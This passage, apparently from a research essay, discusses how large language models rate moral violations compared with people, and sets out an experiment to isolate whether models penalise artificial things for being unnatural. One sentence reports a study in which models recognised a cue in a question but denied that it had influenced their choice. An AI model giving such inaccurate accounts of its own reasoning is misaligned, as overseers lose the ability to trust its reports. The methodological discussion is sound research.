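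Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models from six companies to rate how wrong the behaviour was in each of 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour, from 0 to 4. Kirgis then compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans from 2015. On average, the models were stricter than people about violations of care, fairness and liberty, and more lenient about violations of purity, loyalty and authority. The biggest gap was for loyalty.

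More capable models from the same company tended to be further from the human averages. Kirgis describes these models as giving less weight to values like loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty, so the results are not clear evidence that the gap for purity in particular grows with capability. The human ratings were about ten years old, so some of the difference could be due to changes in Americans' views.

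The models' leniency about purity violations does not by itself suggest that they judge unnatural technologies less harshly than the average American does. Concern about purity went with opposition to modified food among Royzman and colleagues' students, but the two need not be linked in a language model. One of Kirgis's examples of a purity violation is a man who has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it for dinner. A model could be lenient about this and still score a synthetic vitamin below a natural one.

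The scores may also depend on the instructions a model receives. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) found that prompts could make a model emphasise a particular foundation. Models told to emphasise harm donated 39 percent less in a separate task than models told to emphasise loyalty. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found gaps between the principles models state and their judgments of particular cases. So asking a model whether people should tamper with nature would be a poor substitute for giving it cases to judge.

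### An experiment that could isolate naturalness

A decisive experiment would vary the origin of a thing, its novelty, its risk and its benefit separately. For example, participants might rate whether a hospital should use a compound to prevent infections:

| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Extracted from a plant | Made in a laboratory |
| Novelty | In use for thirty years | Introduced this year |
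| Risk | Harms 1 patient in 10,000 | Harms 1 patient in 100 |
| Benefit | Prevents 90 infections in 100 | Prevents 30 infections in 100 |

Combining these gives 16 versions, eight with a plant compound and eight with a laboratory one. Each plant version has a laboratory version with the same novelty, risk and benefit, so the difference between the two groups' average ratings is the effect of origin alone. If the average were 4.9 for the plant versions and 4.5 for the laboratory versions on a seven-point scale, the penalty for being artificial would be 0.4 points.

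Some further versions should not mention risk. If the penalty were 0.8 points in those versions but only 0.1 when both compounds had the same stated risk, the model would mostly be using naturalness as a proxy for safety.

Other cases should compare harms without the differences in blame that complicated comparing dog bites with stabbings. For instance, a toxic metal that kills the fish in a lake might have seeped from natural rock or from a mine that closed three centuries ago. Half of the technology cases should be about whether to start using something and half about whether to stop, so that researchers don't mistake omission bias for a preference about nature.

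To study aversion to playing God, the researchers should also ask how much each practice, new or established, involves playing God, using separate participants and separate model conversations for this question. They should include some practices from fields such as law, where people accept human authority. If a model, like Waytz and Young's participants, rated a cell procedure as more like playing God when it was new, but did not do so for a sentencing practice, that would be good evidence that the model had learned something similar.

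The researchers would give the same cases to people, base models and chatbots made from those base models. Each person should see only one version of a case, as in Kahneman and Ritov's museum study, and each version should go to a model in a new conversation. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so instead of asking them for a rating, researchers could measure the probability that a model assigns to each possible rating as the next word. Chatbots sometimes refuse to give a moral opinion. For such refusals, *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes a standard follow-up message that asks the model to choose one of the options.

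Researchers should print the rating scale from low to high in half of the questions and from high to low in the other half. They should also balance "approve" with "oppose", rotate the labels, and collect some answers in free text. They should not rely on asking a model whether naturalness influenced it, because *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* reports that models often recognised a cue in a question but denied that it had affected their choice. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the cue and observing whether the answer changes.

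Tests of language models must use cases that have not appeared in published studies. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave models scientific reports about loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Models given reports of a stronger bias showed a stronger bias in their own later answers. A model exposed to reports of the preference for lightning over power lines might likewise repeat the published result.

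Adding cases matters more than having each model answer the same ones repeatedly, because repeating a question only measures the response to that question more precisely. If the penalty for being artificial varied between cases with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, ten cases would give a margin of error of about half a point. A hundred cases would reduce it to about 0.16 points.

If people showed a penalty, the results for the models could help locate its source:

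| Base model | Chatbot | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty like people's | Penalty like people's | The model learned it from ordinary text |
| No penalty | Penalty | Chatbot training introduced it |
| Penalty | No penalty | Chatbot training removed it |
| Small penalty | Much larger penalty | Chatbot training amplified it |

Researchers would need to test several model families to tell whether a pattern was general. They would also need to repeat the experiment when developers released new versions, because one version of Gemini Flash favoured synthetic solutions and a later one favoured biological ones.
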